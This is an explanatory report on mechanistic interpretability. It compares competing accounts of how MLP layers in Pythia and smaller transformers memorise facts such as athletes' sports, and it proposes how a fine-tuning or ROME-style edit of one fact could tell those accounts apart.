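The random layer also suggests another reason why known names produce longer MLP outputs. It returns the stored value plus interference for a stored name, but only interference for an unknown one. Its output should therefore usually be longer for known names, even though its input weights treat all names the same way. Comparing the neurons' activations, before the output weights act on them, would better test whether the hashing itself favours known names.

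Capacity doesn't separate the accounts on the athlete task either. With only three sports, the values are no longer spread over many directions, and the stored facts interfere much more. If the names have little in common, the interference from each of the other athletes has a variance of about 1/m times 2/3. The right sport's lead is then

lead ÷ noise ≈ √(1.5m/F)

This is the same as the estimate for AND neurons that vote on the sport, with m neurons and F athletes. Neither Google DeepMind nor Garcia and colleagues make this comparison, and it ignores shared names. But it suggests that random neurons could be about as reliable as neurons that each recognise a chosen group of athletes.

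Shared names cause more trouble. If each name's vector has length one, two names that share one token have a squared similarity of 1/4. Suppose that among the other Michaels in the store, baseball players outnumber basketball players by five, and that there are no other Jordans. Basketball's lead for Michael Jordan is then 1 − 5/4 = −1/4, so the plain layer outputs "baseball". Squaring the similarity reduces the influence of common first names but doesn't remove it.

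The whitened version can fix this if it has at least as many neurons as facts. Every full name has its own combination of products, so no name's features are a mixture of the others', and the output weights can be set to return each athlete's sport almost exactly. A gated layer with 10,240 neurons, the width of Pythia's, could in principle store the sports of all 1,500 athletes this way, but it would have to do so without disrupting its other functions.

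### Storing the facts in the input weights

An earlier construction stores the facts in the neurons' input weights rather than their output weights. *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, explains it with a simple case that we can apply to names. Suppose that all token vectors are at right angles to each other, and that the input for a name is the first name's vector minus the surname's. The layer has one neuron for each token. The neuron for "Michael" uses its first set of input weights as a gate, which opens only if "Michael" is the first name. Its second set is a table with one number for each surname.

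For the name "Michael Jordan", only the "Michael" gate opens, and its neuron reads the entry for "Jordan", which could be 1 for basketball or −1 for baseball. With d tokens, d neurons can store a separate number for each of the d² − d ordered pairs of different tokens. No neuron recognises a complete name and no step turns the name into a random code, so this store fits neither the single-step account nor the hashing account.

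The general version replaces these gates with random ones. Once the gates are fixed, the output depends linearly on the remaining input weights, so Dugan and colleagues can find those weights by solving linear equations. Each fact adds one equation, and the system has a solution if there are roughly as many adjustable weights as facts.

This gives one number per key, whereas a model needs a whole vector. Building a separate copy for every entry of the vector would take about dF parameters. The researchers avoid this by giving each answer a short random code, with a length proportional to log V, and expanding it with a fixed random matrix. The expanded vector only has to be closer to the right answer than to the others. (The random code here belongs to the answer, so this is not the hashing of names that Google DeepMind proposed.)

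The number of parameters needed also depends on how well separated the answers are. The researchers define the decodability ρ as the largest margin that every answer can have at once, with all vectors scaled to length one. Their construction needs Θ(F log V ÷ ρ²) parameters. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* reports that ρ also predicts how many facts trained MLPs can store. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) adds a version without gates, which is closer to Pythia's design.

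| Type of store | Weights that hold the facts | How the number of parameters grows |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated neurons | input and output weights | dn², for n subjects and n answers |
| Random gates and random outputs (Nichani and colleagues, 2024) | input weights | F log¹²F |
| Random gates and solved input weights | input weights | F log F, for well-separated answers |
| Random input weights, plain version | output weights | F log F, for random keys and values |

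Two stores with the same growth rate can therefore hold their facts in different weights. Knowing that an MLP layer stores a fact doesn't tell us whether the fact is in the layer's input weights or its output weights.

### Using the store inside a transformer

In a transformer, the vector that attention passes to the MLP also carries traces of other tokens, so it isn't an exact key and the store has to tolerate some error. According to Hazy Research, the random layer still returns the right fact if the error stays below about √(d/(F log F)). At a given vector length, storing more facts therefore requires a more precise query.

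Garcia and colleagues tested this with a one-layer transformer that had to find a key among distractor tokens and return its value. They first used trained MLPs of different widths, each storing 2,048 facts. Once the smallest margin was above zero, the MLP answered every exact query correctly. The complete transformer reached high accuracy only with wider MLPs, whose margins were well above zero. The capacity of an isolated MLP therefore overstates how many facts a model can use.

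Dugan and colleagues found a related trade-off, in which spacing the answers further apart let an MLP store more facts but made them harder for a transformer to use. The outputs of the less usable MLPs could change sharply after a small change in the input. Some of this sensitivity is hard to avoid in a hash, which has to give Michael Jordan and Michael Smith very different codes.

With suitable margins, the hand-built layers also worked inside the transformer. The data-dependent version needed at most three times as many parameters as a trained MLP, a smaller gap than when the layers were tested in isolation. To check that attention was not storing the facts, the researchers trained the transformer around one MLP, then replaced it with another that held different facts. They counted a test as successful only if the transformer gave all the new answers without further training.

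To make this work, Garcia and colleagues had to remove the connection that normally carries the original vector past the attention layer, and fix two of attention's matrices so that these couldn't learn facts. When they measured accuracy on the facts used in training, with no replacement, the transformer stored two to eight times as many facts for the same number of MLP parameters. They conclude that attention was helping to store the facts. Geva and colleagues also found signs of factual storage in attention in GPT-2 and GPT-J.

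They also ran a test with 16,384 books and their authors, using ordinary sentences such as "The author of 1984 is George Orwell". Replacing a trained MLP with one that stored new authors for 10% of the books gave an almost perfect score for changing those facts and preserving the rest. But every title was a single token, as were the keys in the distractor task, so neither test required combining the parts of a name, which is the main difficulty in the athlete task.

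### Memorising random pairs of tokens

A public challenge in 2026 addresses this difficulty. A small network receives two tokens and must return a label. The pairs and their labels are random, so the network has to memorise them, and many pairs share a token, just as athletes share names. The goal is to construct, without gradient descent, weights that memorise as many pairs as a trained network of the same size.

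The organisers first trained many versions of a one-layer transformer to find out which parts mattered, and the MLP mattered most by far. A plain sum of two token vectors, one for each position, worked at least as well as learned attention. The reduced Pythia model receives the same form of input for a two-token name. The number of pairs that the trained networks memorised grew roughly in proportion to their parameter count, apart from a logarithmic factor for the number of labels.

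The organisers' own hand-coded solution gives each label a set of ReLU neurons, some of which it shares with other labels. The input weights, all −1, 0 or 1, keep all of a label's neurons off whenever the input is a pair with that label. When active, a neuron lowers the score of every label whose set includes it. The right label therefore scores exactly zero, while a wrong label scores below zero if at least one of its neurons is active.

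At 90% accuracy, the hand-coded network stored about 9.7 times fewer pairs than a trained one, but its capacity grew at the same rate. At 100% accuracy, it fell further behind as the networks grew. When the organisers kept the hand-coded input weights and trained only the output weights, the network stored about 3.5 times fewer pairs than a fully trained one at both accuracy levels. The remaining gap must come from the input weights, which suggests that training finds much better ways to combine the tokens.

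The trained weights also varied continuously, unlike the hand-coded ones. They formed three loose clusters when the network had to memorise only as many pairs as the hand-coded version could hold, but the clusters largely merged at full capacity. Trained networks seemed to identify labels by which neurons were active, whereas the hand-coded network uses inactive ones. This is closer to the voting in the single-step account, but a one-layer network can't show whether a deeper one would hash names first.

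A construction can have high capacity and still be unrealistic. The organisers can store every possible pair perfectly using one more neuron than there are tokens. Each first token keeps one neuron switched on, and the second token sets that neuron's activation to a number that represents the label. The organisers doubt that training would find this solution. They have similar doubts about Dugan and colleagues' construction, although an early adaptation of it stored more pairs than either of the organisers' own versions, but fewer than a trained network.

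### What capacity reveals about trained models

Dugan and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) and Morris and colleagues (2025) as evidence that language models also store facts at the F log F rate. This counts against a store with a separate neuron for each fact, which would need about 2d weights per fact even with few possible answers. It doesn't help choose between the more efficient designs, because stores with quite different mechanisms have the same growth rate. The rate also leaves out constant factors, and the best hand-built MLPs are still several times less efficient than trained ones.

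Garcia and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs of a middle-layer MLP in Qwen3-0.6B while the model processed Wikipedia text, as a first step towards testing their construction on a real model's vectors. They used the whitened version to store up to 16,384 of these input–output pairs with 98% recall. The number of parameters again grew roughly as F log F, even though the vectors were far from evenly spread. The design can therefore work with realistic vectors, but the pairs came from arbitrary tokens, not from names and facts about them.

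The title of their paper refers to a stronger-sounding result, a proof that any MLP is exactly equivalent to a whitened Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs. But the proof works for almost any sufficiently large set of inputs. If we fed random noise into Pythia's MLP and recorded the outputs, a memory of that noise would describe the layer just as accurately. The equivalence is useful for analysing an MLP, but it isn't evidence that the layer learned its facts one by one or that its input weights act as a hash.

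## What other mechanisms fit the same evidence?

Google DeepMind's tests contradict the strong forms of both accounts, but other mechanisms could produce the same results. Thousands of unreliable neurons might each contribute weak evidence for the answer. Or a single vector might hold all of a person's attributes, and later parts of the model might select the one relevant to the prompt. The researchers came to suspect that pure memorisation involves no meaningful intermediate steps.

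### Many weak classifiers

Bagging trains many predictors separately, each on its own random sample of the data, and averages their answers. After failing to explain the lookup in Pythia 2.8B, Google DeepMind suggested that a network trained to memorise might resemble a bagged model. Each neuron would be a weak classifier, predicting an athlete's sport only slightly better than chance. If the neurons made unrelated errors, the sum of their outputs could still be right.

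In both the single-step and bagging accounts, the model adds up contributions from several neurons. The single-step account also specifies that each neuron detects particular pairs of name tokens and supplies every fact about the athletes it covers. Bagging only describes the statistics of the contributions, so a bagged neuron could respond to any mixture of names, take its input from earlier layers, and help with an athlete's sport but not his team.

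A simple calculation shows why the errors have to be unrelated. Suppose that there are only two sports, and that each neuron's average push towards the right one is 1% of its random variation. One neuron alone would be right 50.4% of the time. For N neurons whose errors have a correlation of ρ with each other,

lead ÷ noise = 0.01√N ÷ √(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 50,000 uncorrelated neurons, the sum would be right 98.7% of the time. A correlation of just 0.0001 would reduce this to 82%, and adding neurons could not raise it above 84%. Many neurons could easily err in the same way if they all responded to a first name that is common among baseball players. Training also adjusts all the neurons together to reduce a shared error, so nothing keeps them independent as separate samples do in bagging. It might even lead some neurons to offset the errors of others, which would work better than bagging.

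Researchers could test for bagging by calculating each neuron's vote on each athlete (its activation multiplied by its fixed effect on the sport score) and checking whether the neurons tend to be wrong about the same athletes. They could also add up the votes of random groups of neurons of different sizes. Under bagging, the correct sport's lead relative to the noise should grow with the square root of the group's size.

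Single-step voting predicts the same growth, so researchers would also have to check which names activate each neuron to tell the two apart. A neuron that detects name tokens should respond to a grid of combinations, such as every pairing of 30 first names with 30 surnames, while the names that activate a bagged neuron need not form a grid.

The baseball neuron in layer 5 is an exception to strict bagging because it distinguishes baseball players from other athletes far too well to count as a weak classifier. But the model usually gets the sport right without it, so most of the lead must come from elsewhere.

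### Layers that repeat the same computation

In a comment on the overview by Nanda and colleagues, a reader called WCargo suggested that MLPs 2 to 6 might all do the same computation, each with a different arrangement of overlapping features. The model would then become more confident with every layer. This is similar to bagging, with whole layers as the classifiers.

If the five layers contributed equally and independently, the lead relative to the noise would reach 45% of its final value after layer 2, then 63%, 77%, 89% and 100% after the next four. The sport probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly, as this predicts, but it jumped between layers 4 and 5, where repetition predicts only a modest gain.

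Nanda replied that the layers depend on one another, because cutting the connections between them damages performance. In its own write-up, the team treats that result as weak evidence, because a fixed transformation in MLP 2 could also explain it.

The test of AND gates is better evidence against repetition. Google DeepMind found that the neurons feeding the sport readout computed only about 23% of the AND signal themselves. If every layer repeated the whole computation from the tokens, that share should be close to 100%. But a later layer could redo the lookup using a partial answer from earlier ones, and this mechanism would fit the results of both tests.

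### Attributes stored together and selected later

Most accounts of recall place the facts in the MLP weights. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that stores them in the subject's embedding, so the MLP only has to select the right one.

Suppose for now that "Michael Jordan" is a single token. In their construction, his embedding consists of blocks, one for each relation: one for his sport, one for his team, and so on. Each block contains a code of +1s and −1s that stands for the attribute. The relation token contributes only its own number, j. Attention adds the two embeddings together, and the MLP then computes, for each block ℓ with code v,

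ReLU(v − p) − ReLU(−v − p), where p = 2|j − ℓ|

In the block requested in the prompt, p is 0 and the code passes through unchanged. In every other block, p is at least 2, which is larger than any entry of the code, so both terms are zero. The MLP does the same thing whatever facts the blocks contain.

For N subjects and R relations, the researchers prove that an embedding with 6R log₂N + 1 entries and an MLP whose width grows only as R log N are enough. Doubling the number of subjects adds just six entries per relation to each embedding. The facts still take up space in the embedding table, which has a row for every subject. A second version has no MLP and uses one attention head per relation to extract the right block. This is closer to Pythia, where attention heads extract the sport.

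To see whether training finds a similar solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with 2 to 16 relations. Each relation was a random one-to-one matching between subjects and attributes, so the models had to memorise everything. With 16 relations, the construction needs 1,153 entries per embedding, but the trained models memorised the facts with 128, packing the attributes much more tightly than separate blocks would. As a control, the researchers fixed the embeddings at random values and trained only the other weights, and those models needed 512 entries for the same number of relations.

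The trained embeddings did contain the attributes in a simple form. For each relation, the researchers fitted a linear map from a subject's embedding to the right attribute, and the map worked almost perfectly on subjects left out of the fitting.

They then replaced every fact in the model. They froze the trained weights, drew new random matchings for all the relations, and gave each subject a new embedding, calculated as the shortest vector from which the existing linear maps would read the new attributes. Without retraining, the model answered questions about the new facts with substantial accuracy. If the MLP had stored which subject goes with which attribute, accuracy should have been at chance. It was close to chance in the control models, whose other weights had to store the facts.

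This is strong evidence that the MLP in these small models had learned a general way to select attributes. The new facts came from the embeddings the researchers calculated, so the result doesn't mean that a model can recall facts it hasn't stored anywhere.

The models' errors also reflect this kind of storage. When the embeddings were too small to hold everything, most wrong answers were right answers to a different question about the same subject. These made up 84% of the errors in a model with 59% accuracy, compared with 39% in a control model with 55% accuracy. Similarly, one of Pythia's attention heads promotes "basketball" even when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from.

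### Can this work for names of two tokens?

The embedding version can't work for most athletes. Michael Jordan shares "Michael" with many other people and "Jordan" with others, so neither token's embedding can hold the facts about him. Adding the two embeddings doesn't help, because no linear map of the sum can respond to a particular pair of names. A table with a row for every pair of tokens would be far too large, since a vocabulary of 50,000 would require 2.5 billion rows. Training can't adjust either token's embedding to suit one athlete, so for the MLPs a two-token name is more like the control with fixed embeddings.

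Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that for names of several tokens, the structure might instead emerge in intermediate layers. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues' overall best guess is that early MLPs produce a "multi-token embedding", a vector for the whole name. Later heads can read many attributes from this vector, as they could from a single token's embedding. This would explain why Pythia looks up an athlete's sport even when the researchers remove the prompt that asks for it.

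Nanda and colleagues checked a related prediction, that early layers should mostly process nearby tokens. They compared each token's vector in ordinary text with its vector when the model received at most nine of the preceding tokens. The cosine similarity in layer 0 was above 0.9 but often below 0.95, and it fell gradually up to layer 10. Early layers therefore process mostly local text, but distant text already has some influence, especially at punctuation and words such as "of" and "and".

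If the early MLPs have to build the vector, geometric recall begins only after the lookup. It describes how later layers could use the vector at "Jordan" after layer 6, but not how MLPs 2 to 6 build it. It is therefore compatible with both the single-step and hashing accounts.

Tests on larger models support this later role. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear maps to the vectors at subjects' names in five models with up to about 14 billion parameters. They scored each map by averaging 1 divided by the right answer's rank in the vocabulary. For people, the score rose from 0.44 at the embeddings to 0.69 at the best layer. The first score may be high because the questions included a person's main language and country of birth, which a name often suggests. These results are also correlations, so they don't show that the models use the information this way.

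The same researchers also trained a small transformer on real facts, which gives a better idea of how much tokens matter. When each word was a separate token, linear maps found the right attribute in the embeddings 71% of the time. In a similar experiment where each subject was one token, the figure was over 97%. We would expect this difference if tokens shared between names can't hold facts about any one of them. Even 71% may be unusually high, because the dataset had only 866 people, and many of their surnames probably belonged to just one person.

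The table shows which Pythia results we would expect under each mechanism. The first column covers both strict bagging and layers that repeat the same computation from the tokens. In the last column, we assume that early layers build a vector for the whole name.

| Result in Pythia 2.8B | Independent weak classifiers | Weak classifiers that use earlier results | Attributes stored together, then selected |
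|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections between the MLPs lowers performance | no | yes | no prediction |
| Neurons' effects on different facts about Jordan are almost unrelated | yes | yes | no prediction |
| Neurons that feed the readout compute only about 23% of the AND signal | no | yes | no prediction |
| The sport becomes readable gradually | yes | yes | no prediction |
| Known names produce longer MLP outputs | yes | yes | yes |
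| MLPs separate names that share tokens, including unknown names | yes | yes | no prediction |
| The model looks up the sport without a prompt that asks for it | no prediction | no prediction | yes |

The idea of weak classifiers that use earlier results passes every test that applies to it, mainly because it rules out little. It leaves open what the earlier results are. They could be codes for whole names, in which case partial hash-and-lookup would be one version of bagging.

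### Does memorisation leave any steps to find?

All of these mechanisms would require the lookup to have an organisation we could describe. Google DeepMind argues that it may not have one, because of what memorisation involves.

In a pure memorisation task, known examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone work out Donovan Mitchell's team.

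The researchers distinguish microfeatures, which apply to one example or a few closely related ones (such as "is Michael Jordan"), from macrofeatures, which apply to many (such as "the first name is George"). The terms are modelled on microstates and macrostates in statistical physics. The microstate of a gas specifies the position and velocity of every molecule, while the macrostate gives overall properties that are easy to measure.

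A macrofeature helps only if it is relevant to the answer. Suppose a model has to learn the colours of points on a page. If the red and blue points form a checkerboard, the square a point falls in is a relevant macrofeature, because it determines the colour. If the colours are random, there is no such feature and the model has to memorise every point.

If a task had a relevant macrofeature, a model could use it to guess the answers for new examples, so the task would not be pure memorisation. In a pure memorisation task, a model's intermediate results must therefore be either irrelevant macrofeatures, such as the first name, or arbitrary combinations of microfeatures. A rough version of the answer can also appear partway through the computation, as it does in Pythia, because the intermediate vector already contains part of the final sum. But researchers can't divide the computation into meaningful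 steps as they usually hope to.

One description is always available. For a finite list of names, we can describe any neuron exactly by giving its output for each one:

neuron = 3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + …

In this reading, each neuron is a lookup table and the network's output is the sum of these tables. Training finds tables whose sum gives the right answer for each name. Any network can be described this way on a finite set of inputs, including networks that generalise. But some neurons have a better description, such as a neuron that detects vertical edges, which need not be described by a list of images. Google DeepMind argues that neurons in a purely memorising network have no better description than their lookup tables.

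This reading explains very little, because the tables would have about 77 million entries (1,500 athletes times 51,200 neurons) to account for only 1,500 answers.

The argument gives a good reason not to expect neurons that represent meaningful groups of athletes, but the computation could still have structure. If a model hashed names and then looked them up, we would understand what each layer was for, even though a name's hash code is an arbitrary mixture of microfeatures. Similarly, Hazy Research's published formula for building a fact-storing MLP explains every weight in the layer, although individual neurons have no meaning.

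Google DeepMind's researchers accept that the lookup could be organised in an understandable way, such as bagging, but they know of no efficient way to search through such hypotheses. When a test rules one out, similar ones survive, and these are often harder to test. The researchers also doubt that finding such a structure would be much use without meaningful intermediate steps. They suggest asking why a model gives an answer instead of how, for example with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to that answer.

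The argument is also about one fact at a time. A model that stores a dozen facts about Michael Jordan could use the feature "is Michael Jordan" for all of them, so identifying him first may be efficient. Nanda and colleagues think it fairly likely that models have such a feature for each known person. Yona and colleagues linked neurons in Qwen2.5-7B to individual people and places, which is good evidence that some models do. These features are microfeatures, so they don't contradict the argument, but they are still meaningful intermediate steps. They wouldn't explain how the weights combine the tokens to identify the person.

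### Memorisation with rules of thumb

Few real tasks are pure memorisation. To form an English plural, a model can usually add "s", but it has to memorise exceptions such as "children". Google DeepMind calls this kind of task memorisation with rules of thumb. Researchers can look for the macrofeatures behind the rules, although the exceptions may remain unexplained.

A model can solve part of the sports task from simple clues in the tokens. Some surnames reveal the sport, and the cultural origin of a name may also be a clue. But a probe on the plain sum of the tokens was right only about half the time, far less often than a probe after the lookup, so the model can't be relying mainly on these clues.

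Another kind of rule connects facts to each other. Google DeepMind gives the example of points that each have a colour and a shape, where nearly all the blue points are circles. A model should be able to memorise both properties more efficiently together than separately. Facts about athletes are connected too, since anyone who plays for the Chicago Bulls plays basketball. A model could store the team and derive the sport from it, which would make the team a meaningful intermediate step.

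The test of nine facts about Jordan gives some evidence against this mechanism. If the model used it, the neurons that supplied his team should also have mattered for his sport, but the correlations between neurons' effects on different facts were very low. The evidence is limited because interference from other athletes could hide the connection.

### The unpublished toy experiments

Nanda and colleagues also looked for structure in networks with one or two MLP layers, which they trained only to assign random labels to pairs of integers. This task had no surnames that could hint at the answer. They report that these networks were no easier to interpret than Pythia, and that they found neither sparse activity nor meaningful intermediate states.

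They never published the details of these experiments. Their overview says the fourth post in the series covers them, but Lawrence Chan pointed out that the post doesn't mention any trained models. In January 2024, he added that the authors had told him privately they had run several toy experiments and left them out because the results were all negative.

It is hard to know how much weight to give these results because other researchers can't check how large the networks were, how close they were to full capacity or which kinds of structure the team looked for. Capacity could matter a lot. In the 2026 challenge on memorising random token pairs, the clusters in the trained weights largely disappeared at full capacity.

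### The researchers' own verdict

Nanda and colleagues stopped trying to explain the mechanism after six or seven person-months of full-time work. They suspected it might be fundamentally uninterpretable, but said they were far from ruling out an explanation. They recommended treating the early layers as a black box and studying the vectors those layers produce. They acknowledged that, without understanding how the layers work, researchers may find it hard to check whether they have found all the facts the layers supply.

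About a year after publication, Nanda reviewed the project. He still thought the original idea was good, and he called the project one of the studies of factual recall he trusts most, though he admitted he was biased. But he considered the results fairly negative, said the work had taken much longer than it should have, and had seen little research that built on it.

He thought the useful lesson was to give up on the most ambitious forms of mechanistic interpretability and try other approaches, such as transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer with a wider one in which only a few neurons are active at a time. This judgement about which research is worth pursuing doesn't favour either account of the lookup. One team's failure to explain five layers of a 2023 model is only limited evidence that no explanation exists.

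## What would each account predict if one fact were changed by training?

Google DeepMind tested Pythia 2.8B without training it further. In late 2024, a reader, Roger Dearnaley, commented on the overview by Nanda and colleagues, proposing to train the lookup layers to associate one athlete with a different sport, then check which weights had changed. He expected the results to distinguish the single-step account from the hashing account, and to reveal bagging or a combination of mechanisms.

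Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The predictions and calculations below are this report's own, except for the formula behind the editing method ROME. They suggest that the experiment would settle less than Dearnaley hoped, because several accounts predict the same changes and the training procedure creates its own patterns.

### The proposed experiment

Dearnaley would keep only MLP layers 2 to 6, freeze attention, and start from Pythia's existing weights. The training data would pair every athlete's name, in the form in which it enters layer 2, with the athlete's sport. One athlete would get a new sport, so Michael Jordan might become a baseball player. Famous athletes would appear more often than obscure ones, as they did in the original training text. Training would minimise

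loss = prediction error + λ₁ Σⱼ |Δwⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ (Δwⱼ)²

where Δwⱼ is the change in weight j from its starting value. The second term is an L1 penalty and the third is an L2 penalty, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their strengths. Both discourage unnecessary changes, but in different ways.

Once the layers had learned the altered set reasonably well, researchers would record which weights and neurons had changed. They would repeat the training several times for the same athlete, then for many other athletes and sports. Dearnaley thought it would be even more interesting to alter an unrelated fact too, such as an athlete's shirt number. He acknowledged that this would take a lot of computation and that researchers would have to tune the settings to keep each change as localised as possible.

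The reduced model gets the sport wrong for roughly one athlete in seven. If the training data gave the true sports, training would also correct those errors, and most of the weight change might have nothing to do with Jordan. Using the model's existing answers as the labels for every athlete except Jordan would avoid this. Shirt numbers would need a new readout, because the probe built from head L16H20 only gives scores for three sports.

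Repeated runs could also agree only because they all start from the same weights and differ just in the order of the training examples. Adding a little random noise to the starting weights would make agreement between runs more informative.

The size of the changes would partly depend on how often each example appeared. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that 24 training steps on one repeated sentence changed a model's weights more than 24 steps on varied examples. A larger change for a famous athlete might therefore reflect repetition in the training data rather than how the model stored the fact.

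### The smallest change that replaces one fact

Since the penalties favour small changes, a useful starting point is the smallest change that would work. Leaving out the constant, we can write an MLP layer's output as Bφ(x), where φ(x) lists the neurons' activations for the input x, and B is the matrix of their output weights. Let k be the input for "Michael Jordan", and let δ be the desired change in the output, which adds "baseball" and removes "basketball". The change in the matrix, ΔB, then has to satisfy

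ΔB φ(k) = δ

Many matrices do. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

ΔB = δφ(k)ᵀ ÷ ‖φ(k)‖²

This is because each row of ΔB must have a particular dot product with φ(k), and the shortest vector with a given dot product points in the same direction as φ(k). So each neuron's output weights change in proportion to how active it is for Michael Jordan, and the output weights of neurons that are inactive for him don't change.

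The new matrix also affects other names. For another input x, the output changes by

ΔB φ(x) = δ × (φ(k) · φ(x)) ÷ ‖φ(k)‖²

The fraction that multiplies δ is the spill-over. Suppose all token vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. Without hashing, φ returns the sum of a name's two token vectors. The vectors for Michael Jordan and Michael Smith then have an inner product of 1, and each has a squared length of 2, so half of the change spills over to Michael Smith. If the layer squares the similarity between names, the spill-over is 1²/2², or a quarter. With a perfect hash, it is zero.

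A spill-over well below one half therefore indicates that the layer has separated names that share a token, which is the purpose of hashing. But single-step neurons could also produce this result, because an AND gate separates such names too. Suppose each neuron covers 30 athletes chosen at random, and there are 100 equally common surnames. About a quarter of the neurons that respond to Michael Jordan would then also respond to Michael Smith, which is the same spill-over that squared similarity gives.

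| What the activations represent | Spill-over to a name that shares one token | Spill-over to a name that shares none |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two tokens | 50% | 0% |
| Random ReLU neurons without biases | 61% | 32% |
| Squared similarity | 25% | 0% |
| AND neurons that each cover 30 athletes | about 25% | about 6% |
| Perfect hash | 0% | 0% |

The random ReLU layer does slightly better than the plain sum, which uses no hashing, once background overlap is subtracted. Without that correction, it seems to do worse. Its activations are never negative, so any two names overlap somewhat, even if they share no token. Counting only the spill-over above that background gives (61 − 32) ÷ (100 − 32), or about 43%. Pythia's GELU neurons are also mostly positive when active, so researchers would need to make the same correction.

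Comparing layers would be a better way to separate the two accounts. The spill-over should be about the same in layers 2 to 6 if every neuron works directly from the tokens, but it should fall from layer to layer if the layers gradually turn names into codes. Researchers could measure this without retraining, because the formula uses only the activations that Pythia already produces.

### Protecting the other facts

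Unlike the plain smallest edit, the version ROME uses takes account of what else the matrix stores. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat an MLP's output matrix as a linear associative memory and look for the matrix that returns the new value for one key while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

Let the columns of Φ be the activations for a large sample of existing inputs, and let the columns of V be the outputs that go with them. The derivation assumes that B already fits these pairs as well as possible, in the least-squares sense, which means that

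BΦΦᵀ = VΦᵀ

Requiring the new matrix B̂ to return a chosen value for φ(k) adds one term, with an unknown vector Λ:

B̂ΦΦᵀ = VΦᵀ + Λφ(k)ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for ΦΦᵀ gives (B̂ − B)C = Λφ(k)ᵀ. The last step is to choose Λ so that the output for Michael Jordan changes by exactly δ:

ΔB = δ(C⁻¹φ(k))ᵀ ÷ (φ(k)ᵀC⁻¹φ(k))

If all directions of activation were equally common and uncorrelated, C would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and this would again be the smallest edit. Otherwise, C⁻¹ moves the change away from directions that other inputs use heavily.

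Suppose a layer has two neurons that are equally active for Michael Jordan, so φ(k) = (1, 1). Their activations on other text are unrelated, and the first neuron's average squared activation there is nine times the second's. The smallest edit splits the change equally between them, while the protected edit puts 10% on the first neuron and 90% on the second. With the protected edit, an input that activates only the first neuron, with a strength of 1, would receive 10% of the change instead of 50%. The protected edit changes the second neuron more because that neuron is less active on other text, even if it contributed little to recalling Jordan's sport before the edit.

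Meng and colleagues calculate φ(k) by averaging the activations at the end of the name across 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens. To find the new output, they search for a vector that makes the model give the new answer without much changing how it completes "Michael Jordan is a". They then apply the formula. C comes from 100,000 random samples of Wikipedia text, according to *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024), so it protects ordinary text on average and gives no particular athlete extra protection.

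ROME's formula is equally compatible with either account of storage. Garcia and colleagues proved that any MLP is equivalent to a whitened memory of its own inputs and outputs. If C is computed from the same inputs, ROME's edit amounts to replacing one stored value in that memory, whether the neurons are AND gates or random.

Dearnaley's training would instead protect the other athletes by including them in the data. This would remove any spill-over onto those athletes, whatever the mechanism, so researchers would have to look for spill-over in names outside the training set.

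Suppose that many other athletes are called Michael but none is called Jordan. Without hashing, training can leave the other Michaels unchanged only by attaching the new sport to the surname, so an invented Keith Jordan would receive almost all of the change. With squared similarity, the smallest change that leaves the other Michaels unchanged puts a third of the effect on the surname and two-thirds on the combination of names, so Keith Jordan would receive a third. Again, single-step neurons could also produce a small effect on Keith Jordan.

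### Predictions for five mechanisms

The predictions below assume that training alters the fact at the storage location proposed in each account. Nanda doubted this in his reply to Dearnaley, because training could instead cancel the old fact by adding a new one in another layer.

On the single-step account, the neurons that recognise Michael Jordan also output his sport, so training the model to change his sport should change their output weights. Changing their input weights would make them respond less to his name and disturb everything else they supply about him. These neurons should be spread over layers 2 to 6, and the same ones should change when training alters his shirt number.

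**A layered hash with attribute neurons.** Changing a basketball neuron's output weights would affect every basketball player, so training has to change input weights. If h is Jordan's code, the smallest change that raises a neuron's input by z is

Δ(input weights) = zh ÷ ‖h‖²

This change has the same form as the smallest edit to the output matrix. The input weights of the baseball neurons should move towards h, and those of the basketball neurons away from it. Editing his shirt number should change the input weights of different neurons, but still along h. In Pythia, the obvious neuron to check is the baseball neuron in layer 5.

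**A one-layer random-feature memory.** In the plain version of the design by Garcia and colleagues, only the output matrix depends on the facts. Recalculating it after Jordan's sport changes from v to v′ would alter it by

ΔB = (v′ − v)φ(k)ᵀ ÷ F

where F is the number of facts. Apart from its scale, this is the smallest edit. Nearly every neuron in the layer has some activation for Jordan, so nearly every neuron's output weights change. An edit to his shirt number changes the same neurons by the same relative amounts, just as in the single-step account.

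If thousands of weak classifiers contribute to the answer, as in the **bagging** account, training can change the sport the model gives for Jordan by slightly adjusting many of them, in any layer. This account doesn't determine whether the input or the output weights would change.

**Facts stored in embeddings.** In the model proposed by Ravfogel and colleagues, training would most naturally change a fact by changing the subject's embedding, but Dearnaley's experiment keeps the inputs fixed. Training would have to add an exception for Jordan in the MLPs instead, so the result wouldn't show where his sport was stored. Testing this account would require trainable embeddings and single-token subjects, because changing the embedding of "Jordan" would also affect facts about the country.

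Ravfogel and colleagues provide some evidence of how such an edit would behave. In their small trained transformers, they calculated the smallest change to a subject's internal vector that would replace one attribute. In models with enough capacity, the answer about that attribute usually changed as intended, while answers about the subject's other attributes mostly stayed the same. A sport edit and a number edit should therefore change the same embedding in different directions.

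| Account | Layers that change | Weights that change | Overlap between sport and number edits | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step neurons | 2 to 6 | output | same neurons | high if the change is spread out, lower if the penalty allows only a few neurons |
| Layered hash with attribute neurons | mostly 5 and 6 | input | different neurons, same input direction | high |
| One-layer random-feature memory | one layer | output | same neurons | as for single-step neurons |
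| Bagging | 2 to 6 | input, output or both | depends on which weights change | low for individual neurons if the penalty allows only a few |
| Facts in embeddings | none, if the embeddings can change | embeddings | same embedding, different directions | high |

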